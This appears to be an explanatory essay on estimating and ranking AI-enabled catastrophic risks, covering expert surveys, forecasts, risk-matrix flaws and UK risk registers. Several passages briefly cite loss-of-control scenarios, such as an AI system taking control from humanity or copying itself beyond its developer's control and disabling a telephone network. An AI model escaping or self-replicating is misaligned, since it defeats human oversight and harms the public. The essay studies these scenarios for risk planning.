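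The experts expected less harm from all 24 risks under pragmatic mitigations than under "business as usual" (no new AI-specific safeguards), but they still gave every risk at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. Five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities; weapons and cyberattacks; power centralisation; environmental harm; and inequality and unemployment.

It is hard to know what caused the fall. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of mitigation short to avoid steering the experts, and accept that different experts may have imagined different policies. They also point out that risks with high starting figures had more room to fall. That can't fully explain the pattern, because competitive dynamics started lower than dangerous capabilities but fell by more than half, compared with about 44%. The same experts also rated both scenarios, and someone asked how bad things would be with sensible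 safeguards will naturally give a lower answer. The fall is evidence that experts believe mitigation would help, but it doesn't measure how much it would help.

The choice of experts probably pushed the figures up. People who are worried about AI are more likely to answer a survey on its risks, and of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, only 20% took part. Participants rated their own specialities, which they may have chosen because those dangers worried them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with strong forecasting records did. Some risks also had few specialists, with only 34 experts claiming expertise in environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10%.

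On the other hand, the experts answered before the Hugging Face break-in and the other events of 2026, so some might give higher figures today. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as a summary of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies, and a table should label them that way.

### How forecasters' figures compare

Forecasting tournaments produced far lower numbers, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for a far larger disaster, one with 800 million deaths.

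The thresholds alone could account for the difference. The drop from 21.5% to 0.35% is a factor of about 61. An 800-fold increase in deaths would produce that drop if each tenfold increase made a disaster about four times less likely. To get down to 0.01%, each tenfold increase would have to make it about 14 times less likely. Nobody knows how steeply the likelihood actually falls for disasters caused by AI. The Delphi figures also include catastrophes that cost $100 billion and kill nobody, so the comparison can't show whether those figures are right.

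Saeri and colleagues say that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, and cite the Metaculus question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*. On that question, 36 forecasters put the chance of an event causing at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage at 25%. The death threshold is a thousand times lower than the Delphi study's and the period is longer, both of which should make the event more likely. But the financial threshold is twice as high, and the LessWrong post *Probability of AI-caused disaster* explains that the question excludes disasters that a human orders an AI system to cause, which leaves out most of "weapons and cyberattacks". The similarity of the two figures, both near 20%, is therefore weak support for either.

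A closer match comes from Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group whose members considered a million deaths from AI within ten years. Six forecasters gave 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. One of them explained the reasoning in steps: a 40% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years, a 70% chance of a million deaths if it arrives, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Together these give:

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40

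A reader who disagrees can see exactly where. For example, someone who accepts the rest but gives superintelligence only a 10% chance gets 25%. Another forecaster admitted wavering between 0.2% and 20%, a hundredfold range.

Samotsvety combined the six answers into 9.7% using a geometric mean, which gives very high answers less influence than an ordinary average. An ordinary average, which the Delphi study uses, would be 17.3%. If the risk were constant over time, 9.7% over ten years would be about 5% over five. That estimate covers AI as a whole, so the Delphi panel looks considerably more pessimistic than these forecasters, even allowing for the financial route to catastrophe.

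### What 18 risks imply together

Each row can look plausible even when the whole table does not, so it helps to calculate what the rows imply together. If the risks are independent, 18 of them at 10% each give about an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. With mitigations, 24 risks at 5% each would still give about 71%. However, Saeri and colleagues expect catastrophes to be correlated.

Correlation makes a large difference. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI development goes badly in general, in which case each of the 18 risks has a 42% chance of causing a catastrophe. Otherwise each has a 2% chance. Every risk still has a 10% chance overall:

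0.2 × 42% + 0.8 × 2% = 10%

But the chance of at least one catastrophe falls to about 44%, combining near-certainty in the bad case with 1 − 0.98¹⁸, or about 30%, in the good case. The same 18 answers are therefore compatible with an overall chance of 85%, 44% or lower, depending on how much the risks share causes.

An expert who finds 85% absurd should either lower some of the separate figures or explain which risks rise and fall together. At a constant rate, an 85% chance over five years implies about a 38% chance within the first 15 months, so 15 months without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence against the 85%. Future studies could ask experts directly for the chance of at least one catastrophe.

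### RAND's case against relying on probabilities

Willis and colleagues give two main reasons for not building their assessment around probabilities. The first is that there is too little evidence. AI is new, supervolcanic eruptions are rare, and the processes behind extreme climate change are poorly understood. They considered structured surveys of experts but concluded that these would probably be inadequate for very new risks, which left little confidence in an estimate from any source.

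Their second reason is that a single column of percentages would "submerge more information than it would reveal", because the hazards being compared arise in different ways. An asteroid strike follows from orbital mechanics, for example, and a nuclear war from human decisions. They instead asked the same questions about each hazard: how it could unfold, what damage it could do, what people could do about it, and how good the evidence is. Unlike a percentage, a description of how a hazard unfolds shows which steps scientists understand and where somebody could intervene.

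They did give numbers where they could. The last column below converts these to five years at a constant rate:

| Hazard | RAND's estimate | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid that could destroy a city | Once in about 100 years | About 5% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 0.0067% a year | About 0.03% |
| Asteroid that could devastate a country | Once in about 100,000 years | About 0.005% |
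| Nuclear war | Published estimates from negligible to over 80% this century | From almost nothing to about 8% or more |
| AI-enabled catastrophe | Deeply uncertain | No figure |

Only natural hazards have firm likelihood estimates. Estimates for nuclear war range from the lowest UK likelihood band to the second highest, and there is no estimate for AI. Willis and colleagues call this deep uncertainty, in which any probability is at best imprecise. They also warn against ignoring threats because they are hard to estimate. A table limited to well-founded probabilities would mostly list natural hazards such as asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions.

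The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that human extinction caused by AI is so unlike any past event that its probability can't be estimated from how often similar events have happened. The argument is strong for extinction but weaker for smaller catastrophes. Cyberattacks happen every year, for example, so analysts can learn something about the likelihood of one that costs $100 billion from smaller ones.

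The main objection to RAND's position is that anyone who sets priorities relies on probabilities, whether or not they write them down. Suppose an official can buy either a vaccine stockpile that would halve row A's deaths or, for the same price, spare transformers that would halve row B's damage. At $10 million per life, the stockpile would prevent $50 trillion of harm if the pandemic happened, and the transformers would prevent $50 billion if the grid attack happened. An official who buys the stockpile to prevent the most expected harm is assuming the pandemic is at least one-thousandth as likely as the grid attack.

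That belief is rough, but it is about probability, and colleagues can challenge it only if it is stated. Willis and colleagues themselves judge that some of their hazards are becoming more dangerous and others are not, which is partly a judgement about likelihood. But the example also supports their position, because when one threat could do a thousand times as much preventable damage as another, the official needs only a very rough idea of the odds. Exact probabilities matter more when the choices are close, but nobody has them for close choices between new threats.

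Two UK bodies disagree about whether to estimate the likelihood of "Disease X", a hypothetical pandemic from an unknown pathogen. The Cabinet Office's register gives it a 5–25% chance within five years. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) uses almost the same method but leaves it unscored, because its analysts did not consider the method suitable for an entirely hypothetical threat. They score pandemic influenza and a new coronavirus, and expect Disease X to resemble one of their scenarios. That seems a reasonable compromise, since hospitals can prepare for the known diseases without anyone having to score the unknown one.

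### When there is no single good number

A table can also give more information about likelihood than "8%" or "unknown". In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) points out that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available, but that analysts don't have to ask for them as probabilities. He recommends other tools for handling uncertainty. The book chapter *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* argues for wider use of existing techniques, such as opinion polls, simple models and fault trees, which break a disaster down into the failures that would have to occur.

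The simplest way to improve row B is to give a range for each step. If the chance of a serious attempt is between 20% and 60%, and the chance that it succeeds is between 5% and 40%, the likelihood is between 1% and 24%. That range covers two of the UK's likelihood bands. Most of its width comes from the chance of success, where the high estimate is eight times the low one, compared with three times for the chance of an attempt. The next step would therefore be to test the grid's defences rather than survey attackers' intentions again.

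Row A needs more caution, because natural pandemics are weak evidence about deliberate ones. Its cell might read "probably under 1% in five years; no past cases; depends mainly on whether AI can replace laboratory skill". The analyst should also state what would change the estimate, such as a test in which beginners complete the hardest laboratory steps with help from AI.

The analyst can estimate a probability for row C once it is defined as a specific event, such as a fall from 70% to 40% in the share of adults who trust the vote count. Past surveys from many countries would show how often trust has fallen that far within five years. AI's contribution to such a fall would remain very uncertain. If the analyst still can't give a figure, they should write "not estimated" and the reason in the cell, so that anyone who later sorts the table by likelihood doesn't mistake the missing figure for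 a zero.

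## Rank the threats

A risk matrix ranks threats by combining their likelihood and impact. Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026), for emergency planning in one English county, has the national register's five likelihood bands along one side and five levels of impact along the other. Each cell belongs to one of four classes, from low to critical. A planner finds each threat's cell, reads off its class and starts with the critical threats.

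Many organisations multiply the two levels instead, so that a likelihood of 4 and a severity of 5 give a score of 20. But the levels are ordinal, meaning they record only an order. A 4 is higher than a 2 but not necessarily twice as high, and any other rising set of numbers would work equally well as labels. The score therefore only resembles an expected loss, which is a probability multiplied by an amount of damage.

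The product of likelihood and severity depends on the arbitrary numbers used to label their levels. A threat with likelihood 2 and severity 5 scores 10, and one with likelihood 3 and severity 3 scores 9. If an analyst relabels the five levels 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6, the first threat scores 12 and the second 16. The ranking reverses even though the analyst has learned nothing new about either threat. Pickering's *Risk matrices* also links this multiplication to ranking errors.

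### How a blackout outranks a pandemic

With UK-style bands and five-year likelihoods, the first two rows of the invented table come out like this:

| | Row A: engineered pandemic | Row B: grid attack |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.3%, level 2 | 8%, level 4 |
| Deaths | 10 million, level 5 | 5,000, level 5 |
| Product of the levels | 10 | 20 |
| Expected deaths | 30,000 | 400 |

The product makes row B look twice as important as row A, but row A has 75 times as many expected deaths. Row A still ranks higher when row B's $50 billion financial loss is included. At $10 million per life, row B's expected loss is $8 billion and row A's is $300 billion, even without counting the pandemic's economic damage.

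The UK Government's published method plots the two scores instead of multiplying them, but the plot has the same problem. Both threats are in the top row, with the grid attack two columns closer to the worst corner.

The top fatality band causes this. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) uses bands of 1–8 deaths, 9–40, 41–200, 201–1,000 and more than 1,000, with no upper limit. The 2026 register seems to use the same ones, since Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports up to 200 deaths for its "moderate" level. Each band's upper limit is about five times the one below. If the scale continued this way, level 5 would stop at 5,000 deaths and row A would be at level 10. Because the top band is open-ended, both rows are at level 5 and row B is more likely, so no sensible rule that uses only the levels can put row A first.

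This reversal assumes that every death counts, wherever it happens. The UK register concentrates on damage inside the country. If row A's deaths were spread evenly across the world's population, fewer than 100,000 would be in the UK, or fewer than 300 expected deaths. Row B's 400 expected deaths would then be higher, provided that the grid is British. In that case the matrix ranks the two threats correctly, but only by luck, because it would give the same order if the pandemic killed 10 million people in the UK.

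### Cox's results

The risk analyst Tony Cox worked out which colourings of a matrix make sense. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, set three conditions for a matrix with green cells for low priority and red ones for high priority:

- *Weak consistency*: every threat in a red cell has a larger expected loss than every threat in a green cell.
- *Betweenness*: a threat that gets gradually likelier and more damaging must pass through an intermediate colour on its way from green to red.
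- *Consistent colouring*: as far as possible, threats with equal expected losses have the same colour.

These conditions rule out many ways of coloring the table. A red cell can't share an edge with a green one, because some threats in the green cell would then have a larger expected loss than some in the red cell. The column for the lowest likelihood can't contain a red cell either. That column includes probabilities close to zero, so every cell in it contains some threats with almost no expected loss.

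This second restriction is awkward for a table of catastrophes. A threat with a 0.1% chance of killing a billion people has a million expected deaths, yet its cell cannot be red in a consistent matrix that uses the UK's likelihood bands. If a designer colours the cell red anyway, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing 1,001 people also gets top priority, because it falls in the same cell.

Cox also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of threats, for example less than 10%. Its ranking can even be worse than a random one. Eight to Late (2009), a management blog, explains that this can happen when probability and damage are negatively correlated, meaning that more damaging threats tend to be less likely.

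In a small example, probability and damage each range from 0 to 1 and add up to 0.75 for every threat. The matrix divides each into low and high at 0.5. A threat with probability 0.6 and damage 0.15 is high on one side, so it counts as medium priority, and its expected loss is 0.09. A threat with probability 0.4 and damage 0.35 is low on both sides, so it counts as low priority, but its expected loss is 0.14. All the medium threats have expected losses below 0.125 and all the low ones have losses above it, so the matrix always ranks a medium and a low threat in the wrong order, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time.

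Whether the matrix misorders threats depends on where its dividing lines fall as well as on negative correlation. If the two numbers added up to 1.25, the same matrix would correctly order every pair it separated. A designer can't know which case applies without first estimating the threats.

Eight to Late calls negative correlations quite common. Staffordshire's matrix has a weak one. Its five threats with very high impact average below 2.5 for likelihood, compared with about 3 for the rest. That is far from the straight line in the example, so the matrix is probably better than a coin toss, though it may still be wrong about the threats that matter most here.

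### Rankings that depend on the design

In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel review 30 papers from the oil and gas industry, where risk matrices are a standard tool. They conclude that the matrices' rankings are arbitrary because they depend on choices unrelated to the threats.

The ranking can depend on whether 5 or 1 stands for the worst level. Suppose threat A has likelihood 1 and severity 5, and threat B has likelihood 2 and severity 3, with 5 as the worst level. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives A a score of 5 and B a score of 6, so B ranks first. If the scale is reversed, A scores 5 × 1 = 5 and B scores 4 × 3 = 12. A lower score is now worse, so A ranks first.

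Rankings also depend on where each band begins. A threat of severity 5 scores 15 at a likelihood of 4.9% and 20 at 5.1%, though no analyst could defend so fine a distinction. According to a summary in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, no scientific method exists for setting these ranges, and many practitioners take them from their company's guidance. Most of the papers also had inconsistently coloured matrices, in which some red cells represented less risk than some yellow ones.

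Thomas and his co-authors found no published evidence that matrices improve decisions. This doesn't show that matrices make decisions worse. Hardly anyone seems to have run the obvious test of giving similar teams the same threats, with and without a matrix, and comparing their decisions.

### The case for matrices, and some design rules

Matrices have defenders, and most of them don't dispute the mathematics. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, argues that a matrix keeps a workshop on track, shows complicated information concisely and prompts a discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. He also objects that critics study badly defined matrices without the information people put into them. In a workshop, someone might point out that the pandemic in the top row would kill 2,000 times as many people as the blackout beside it.

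That is a fair defence of using the matrix to start a conversation. It doesn't help much when people see the chart without the conversation, as they do with a published national matrix. Careless inputs also don't explain the reversal between rows A and B, since the bands are clearly defined and both threats are in the right ones.

A matrix is probably most useful for screening. With 87 risks to consider, officials can safely set aside a threat that is low on both scales and spend their time on better estimates for the others. Primatech, a process-safety company, advises designers to understand the risk model behind a matrix and to map the levels onto rankings carefully. Several rules follow from the examples above:

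- Give every level a lower and an upper limit, and add levels until the worst threat in the table fits inside one.
- Make each level the same multiple of the level below, on both sides.
- Add the two levels instead of multiplying them.
- Write the estimated probability and damage beside the score.

Adding likelihood and severity levels works on such scales because the levels are logarithmic. On the UK's scales, raising either level by one multiplies expected deaths by about five, so threats whose levels have the same sum have similar expected losses. For example, a threat with likelihood 1 and severity 5 has the same sum, 6, as a threat with 3 and 3. If severity level 5 stopped at 5,000 deaths, a threat in the middle of either cell would have about two expected deaths. But the products of their levels are 5 and 9. Multiplying therefore favours middling threats over rare disasters, which is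 a flaw in a catastrophic-risk table.

With the extended fatality scale, adding the scores gives 2 + 10 = 12 for row A and 4 + 5 = 9 for row B, which is the right order. Multiplying them gives 20 for both rows, so a longer scale is not enough if the analyst still multiplies.

Even this version is approximate. Expected losses within one cell can differ by a factor of almost 25, because each of its two levels covers a factor of five. The order of two threats could be wrong if their sums differ by only 1, but it must be right if they differ by 2 or more, as long as all the levels have limits and the estimates are correct. An analyst who has the original numbers can calculate the expected loss directly.

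### Criteria besides likelihood and severity

A correct ranking by expected loss doesn't tell an official where to spend money, because that depends partly on *tractability*, meaning how much of the loss a given effort would remove. Suppose $1 billion would cut expected deaths by 0.5% in row A (the pandemic) or by half in row B (the grid). Spending it on the pandemic would save 150 lives on average, and spending it on the grid would save 200, even though the pandemic has 75 times as many expected deaths.

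In their Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues did not ask how easily anyone could reduce each risk, and they acknowledge that their priorities rest on perceived danger, not on costs and benefits. They suggest that a catastrophic risk nobody can mitigate might call for restricting deployment, halting development or helping society adapt. By contrast, RAND's assessment, by Willis and colleagues, lists possible measures for each hazard. They know of no credible way to prevent a supervolcanic eruption. For AI, they list several ways to prevent harm, such as human oversight and the ability to roll a system back, but they mark response and recovery as "not applicable" because the pathways and outcomes are too uncertain.

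*Neglect* is the lack of existing work on a threat. It matters because the first measures are often the cheapest, so the next dollar may achieve more against a threat with no budget than against one that already has billions. But an analyst who has estimated what the next $1 billion would achieve has already taken existing work into account, so adding points for neglect would count it twice.

*Timing* affects which threats to act on first. The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) covers several periods, and Atelier Horizons' *wef global risks 2026 digest* ranks harmful outcomes of AI fifth for the ten years to 2036. A distant threat can deserve attention now if the remedy is slow. If spare transformers took four years to build, for instance, an official worried about a grid attack in 2031 would have to order them by 2027.

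*Reversibility* separates losses people can repair from those they can't. Engineers can rebuild a power grid in months or years, while a dictatorship that controlled advanced AI might last for centuries. It makes sense to give permanent losses extra weight, even when the immediate damage is the same, because a society that survives a mistake can learn from it and change course.

*Vulnerability* describes who would suffer and how badly. FEMA's National Risk Index combines expected losses from natural disasters with measures of social vulnerability and community resilience, according to GAO, the US government's auditor. The Delphi experts rated AI users and affected members of the public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and mostly rated companies that supply computing power and data as minimally vulnerable. In their ratings, the most exposed industries were information,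 finance and national security. If row B's 5,000 deaths already include the elderly patients who would die without heating, analysts who raise the row's score because those patients are vulnerable count them twice.

Keeping these criteria in separate columns is safer than scoring each from 1 to 5 and adding up the scores. The total would depend on weights that nobody has justified, and a 3 for timing has no natural relation to a 3 for vulnerability. With separate columns, an official can rank threats by expected loss first, then check whether another column gives a specific reason to move a threat up or down.

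### RAND's chart of evidence and extent

Willis and colleagues plot hazards by the quality of the evidence and the geographic extent of the consequences, from regional to global. The hazards appear as ovals whose size and position reflect qualitative judgements. Some hazards have several ovals because the evidence differs between versions. Small asteroids are separate from large ones, and intentional pandemics from natural ones.

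AI has two ovals, one for its effects on existing risks and one for unaligned artificial general intelligence (a system with broad human-level abilities whose goals conflict with ours). The evidence for both is weak, and there is little rigorous modelling to make up for that. The two differ more in extent. A system that took control from humanity would be a global disaster, while AI's effect on an existing risk could range from a regional blackout to a nuclear war.

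The chart helps to choose the kind of response to each hazard, not to rank hazards by severity. The team recommends plans and strategies where the evidence is adequate, research where more evidence could be found, and flexible planning where the uncertainty will remain. Row A belongs with intentional pandemics, for which the report finds little evidence, although it finds strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase. For row A, it might be sensible to start by funding a study of how much AI helps beginners in a laboratory, along with measures such as better ventilation that would be useful in any pandemic.

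A threat should not automatically rank lower because the evidence about it is weak. Weak evidence means the estimate could be far too high or far too low. When the possible loss is very large, finding out which can be worth a lot of money.

### Ranking by discussion

Some threats have no numbers to multiply or add, so a panel compares written descriptions instead, a method called deliberative ranking. Each description has the same headings, such as who could die, how long the damage would last and how well scientists understand the threat. Panel members usually rank the threats alone, then discuss their reasons and rank again.

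Row C, the loss of trust in elections, could finally be ranked this way. The panel would read that trust in the vote count might fall from 70% to 40% for ten years, then decide whether that is worse than a blackout that kills 5,000 people. No formula can settle this, because it depends on what people value. The panel could use RAND's hazard summaries, which all cover the same questions, as its descriptions.

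Public Safety Canada uses a related method. Its *National Risk Profile Methodology* describes sessions in which people from all levels of government, Indigenous organisations, universities, businesses and charities assess the likelihood and impact of scenarios. Participants judge the scenarios on fixed criteria rather than comparing whole threats with each other, but the sessions include people whom a panel of specialists would leave out.

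One weakness is that a different panel might rank the threats differently. A confident speaker can also sway the discussion, and people are poor at weighing differences between very large death tolls. Organisers can reduce these problems by collecting the first rankings in private and printing expected losses in each description. They can also have two panels rank the same threats separately. If both put the pandemic first but disagree about row C, officials can rely more on the pandemic's rank than on row C's.

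### What the Delphi experts worried about

The Delphi study contains two rankings that don't match. For severity, experts rated only the risks they knew about. In a separate question, every expert saw all 24 risks and chose the three that concerned them most over the next five years. These were the most common choices:

| Risk | Experts who chose it | Among the five highest by average severity? |
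|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% | Yes |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% | Yes |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% | No |
| Loss of a shared reality | 21.6% | No |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% | Yes |

If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have received about 12.5%, so even the leading concern was chosen only about twice as often as it would have been by chance. Competitive dynamics and false information were among the five most severe risks but not among the five top concerns. The widest gap Saeri and colleagues point out is for overreliance and unsafe use, which ranked 8th by concern and 20th by severity.

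They suggest that some risks may be more prominent in non-specialists' minds, or that experts care about something the severity scale misses. A simpler explanation for part of the gap might be that the concern question was about causing harm, and an expert could reasonably expect overreliance on AI to harm many people without causing a catastrophe.

The severity ranking isn't a firm standard for judging the concerns, either. Its top five risks have averages between 3.44 and 3.49 on a scale of 1 to 5, so their order means very little. Averaging ordinal levels also hides the worst outcomes. Suppose one risk has a 20% chance of level 5 and an 80% chance of level 3, while another is equally likely to be level 3 or level 4. The first averages 3.4 and the second 3.5, so the second ranks higher. But level 5 starts at a million deaths, so the first risk has at least 200,000 expected deaths. If a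 typical level 4 disaster killed 10,000 people, the second would have about 5,000.

MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* plots the 24 risks by expected severity on one axis and likelihood of significant harm on the other. Unlike in an ordinary risk matrix, both axes come from the same 100 points, which each expert divides among severity levels. Moving points from "minor" to "catastrophic" therefore raises a risk on both axes, and multiplying the two scores would count likelihood twice.

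### How much worse is extinction?

So far, every death has counted equally. Many people think human extinction would be worse than the deaths of everyone alive, because it would also prevent all future generations. Willis and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definition of existential risk covers both extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Others hold that people who will never be born cannot be harmed, so extinction is terrible only because it harms the living.

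The choice can change the ranking. Suppose the invented table has a row E, human extinction caused by AI, with a one-in-a-million chance within five years. If we count only the 8 billion people alive now, row E has 8,000 expected deaths and ranks below row A, which has 30,000. If extinction is as bad as 30 billion deaths, the two rows are equal. For anyone who thinks it is worse, row E comes first.

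Row A's expected loss also rises with the weight on extinction if a pandemic could start a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Suppose one such pandemic in 10,000 would end that way. If extinction is as bad as a trillion deaths, row A's expected loss rises from the equivalent of 30,000 deaths to 330,000. Row E still ranks first with a million, but that is about three times row A's expected loss instead of 33 times.

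The main objection to giving extinction a very large weight is that the ranking then depends almost entirely on a probability nobody can check. No evidence can distinguish a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-ten-million chance of an event that has never happened, yet the difference would decide which threat comes first. Somebody could push almost any threat to the top by describing a far-fetched way for it to end humanity. But leaving extinction out of the ranking treats its probability as zero.

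The ethical question matters less if extinction is more probable. Saeri and colleagues cite a tournament estimate of roughly 3% for human extinction from AI this century. At a constant rate, that is about 0.2% in five years, or 16 million expected deaths among people now alive. Extinction would then rank far above row A, even without extra weight for future generations. Someone who believes 3% and someone who believes one in a million disagree mostly about facts, although they often sound as if they disagree about values.

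Willis and colleagues also quote a warning from Bostrom and Milan Ćirković that it would be "perverse" if studying possible catastrophes drew attention away from actual ones. Cardiovascular disease kills more than 20 million people a year, so it will almost certainly kill more than 100 million in five years. It would rank above every threat in the table by expected deaths, and it is missing only because the table covers AI-enabled threats.

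Analysts can show the effect of these views by ranking the threats twice, once counting extinction as 8 billion deaths and once giving it a larger, stated weight. The UK's scale and the Delphi study's scale don't allow this because both score extinction as 5, the same score that the UK's scale gives a disaster that kills 1,001 people and the Delphi study's gives one that kills just over a million. A separate level for extinction would let readers apply their own weight.

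## Look for slow, cumulative and connected harms

A ranking orders the rows already in the table, and most of those rows describe a single event. Row C, the loss of trust in elections, does not. Suppose trust in the vote count starts at 70% and falls by two percentage points a year. An analyst with a five-year window asks whether trust will drop to 40% in that time and correctly answers no, because it will only have reached 60%. The analyst who writes the next edition, five years later, also answers no. By the time a third analyst finds that a fall to 40% is likely, trust is already down to 50%. All three were right about their own five years. (Laws that count only single incidents, such as California's, miss slow damage in much the same way.)

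Chains of failure cause a different problem. The UK register has one row for a national power outage and another for the loss of drinking water, although the first can quickly cause the second. Suppose an outage has a 2% chance of happening within five years and would cut off the water nine times out of ten, while the water supply has a 1% chance of failing without one. The likelihood in the water row is then:

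0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 1% = 2.8%

About two-thirds of that comes from the electricity grid. An official who reads only the water row might spend the whole budget on pipes and treatment works, even though generators at the pumping stations would remove more of the risk.

Two rows can also share a cause without either causing the other. In July 2024 one faulty software update crashed computers at airlines, banks and hospitals around the world. The UK Government has since added a row for this kind of shared cause, called "digital resilience failure".

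### Acute and chronic risks in the UK

The UK Government defines an acute risk as a discrete, time-bound event that needs a sudden emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. A chronic risk is a continuous, long-term problem that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. The 95 risks in the 2026 register are acute. AI is on the list of chronic risks, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance (the growing failure of drugs against infections).

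The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in 2025, covers 26 of these problems. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science did not score them, because the usual scoring suits such problems badly. Instead, they collected research on each risk, asked officials and academics to challenge that research, ran workshops on how the risk might develop, and mapped which other risks it could affect.

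The AI entry focuses on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. It covers biased decisions, fraud, disinformation, easier cyber attacks and the automation of office work. In the short term, the government expects that AI-enabled disinformation could increase mistrust of government and the media, especially among people who have lost their jobs. In the longer term, it is unsure how many jobs AI will displace and whether an AI arms race will make international agreement harder. A diagram links AI to five other chronic risks, such as organised crime and the dominance of large technology companies, and to two acute ones: cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The entry does not mention humans losing control of AI.

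Officials also counted the links across the whole list. Weak international institutions directly affect more risks than any other item, because countries that can't cooperate make less progress on climate change, crime and new technology. The dominance of technology companies affects 19 risks and vulnerabilities, but only two chronic risks affect it, so the government concludes that this dominance needs its own measures. These counts help identify problems that contribute to many others, but they treat strong and weak links alike and depend on how finely the list divides the risks. For example, splitting cyber attacks into five kinds in the diagram would give AI four more links without making it any more dangerous.

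The government suggests a workshop for organisations that want to use the analysis. Participants pick several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and write short scenarios in which the risks combine. They choose the most challenging scenario, follow it from one year ahead to twenty or more, and work out how they would respond. In the government's example, criminals use AI to design better ransomware while firms can't find enough skilled security staff, so many stay exposed. Someone who studied either trend alone could easily underestimate the damage. The exercise helps people plan, but they can't use it to decide which scenario deserves the most money, because nobody has estimated how likely each one is.

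### Should AI be on both lists?

In February 2026 the MP Iqbal Mohamed asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which humans lose control of AI, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the government reviews the register's risks to make sure they are the most appropriate scenarios for emergency planning. He added that the 2025 register already refers to AI as a chronic risk and that the science department's AI risk register covers loss of control. He did not say whether the next register would include these scenarios. The UK Government published the new register on July 14, and it still described AI as a chronic risk.

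One rule connects the two lists. Whenever officials update the register, the owner of each acute risk must give evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, show up in it, interact with it and make it worse. The owner of row B might report that AI makes attacks on the grid cheaper, and that people who distrust the government may ignore its instructions during a blackout. The rule works well where AI amplifies an older threat, and it would work better if owners had to state how much of each score comes from AI. It doesn't help with loss of control, which has no row in the acute list.

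There are good reasons to list chronic risks separately from emergencies. Emergency planners need a specific event to rehearse, such as a power cut that affects a given number of people for a given number of days. A hospital can't prepare for something as broad as "AI changes society". Chronic risks are already happening, so nearly all of them would fall in the top likelihood band of the usual matrix and crowd out the emergencies. A separate analysis can also cover decades, while the register covers only the next two or five years.

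The main drawback is that a risk without a score is hard to compare with a pandemic, so it may lose out on funding. The government also updates the chronic list slowly. It plans to publish the next analysis before the end of the current Parliament, which could be as late as 2029. When the government took chronic risks out of the register in 2023, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, asked for a prompt and thorough assessment that included extreme risks and looked 15 to 25 years ahead. The analysis appeared two years later, and its AI entry leaves out what is probably the most extreme risk.

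AI is also unlikely to be only a chronic risk. Tech Monitor reported that the 2023 register, the first to feature AI, described the implications as "spanning chronic and acute". The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps*, an Australian commentary, puts the chance of losing control of an AI system within five years at 10–20%, which falls in the same UK likelihood band as a future pandemic. The comparison needs care, however, because losing control could mean anything from a runaway test to a takeover. The Hugging Face break-in would arguably fit the mildest meaning.

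The UK already splits other subjects between its acute and chronic lists. Terrorist attacks and floods are acute risks, while changes in the nature of terrorism and the climate change that worsens floods are chronic ones. The same split would suit AI. Its effects on work and trust could stay in the chronic analysis, and the register could gain a row for a specific event, such as an AI system copying itself beyond its developer's control and disabling part of the telephone network. Officials could then debate that event's score, which is more useful than debating whether AI as a whole is acute or chronic.

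### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

Separate lists of slow and sudden harms work least well when the two combine. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe (extinction or permanent collapse). On the *decisive* route, one abrupt event causes the catastrophe, typically the actions of a superintelligent AI. On the *accumulative* route, smaller disruptions from many AI systems weaken society over time, until an event that a healthier society would have survived causes a permanent collapse.

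Slow harms can add up unnoticed when they are assessed one at a time. Suppose a country can absorb a shock of 100 units, and five slow harms each reduce its remaining capacity by 15%. Any one of them alone would leave a capacity of 85, enough to survive a shock of 50. All five together would leave 100 × 0.85⁵, or about 44, which is too little to absorb the same shock.

Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has nearly ended rational public debate, criminals break into household devices, surveillance has spread to democracies, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyber attack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, distrust hinders recovery, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The attack is a larger version of row B. An analyst who scored it as if it hit today's society would underestimate the deaths.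 The UK's system would put the attack in the register, but most of the weaknesses that made it so deadly would be in the chronic analysis.

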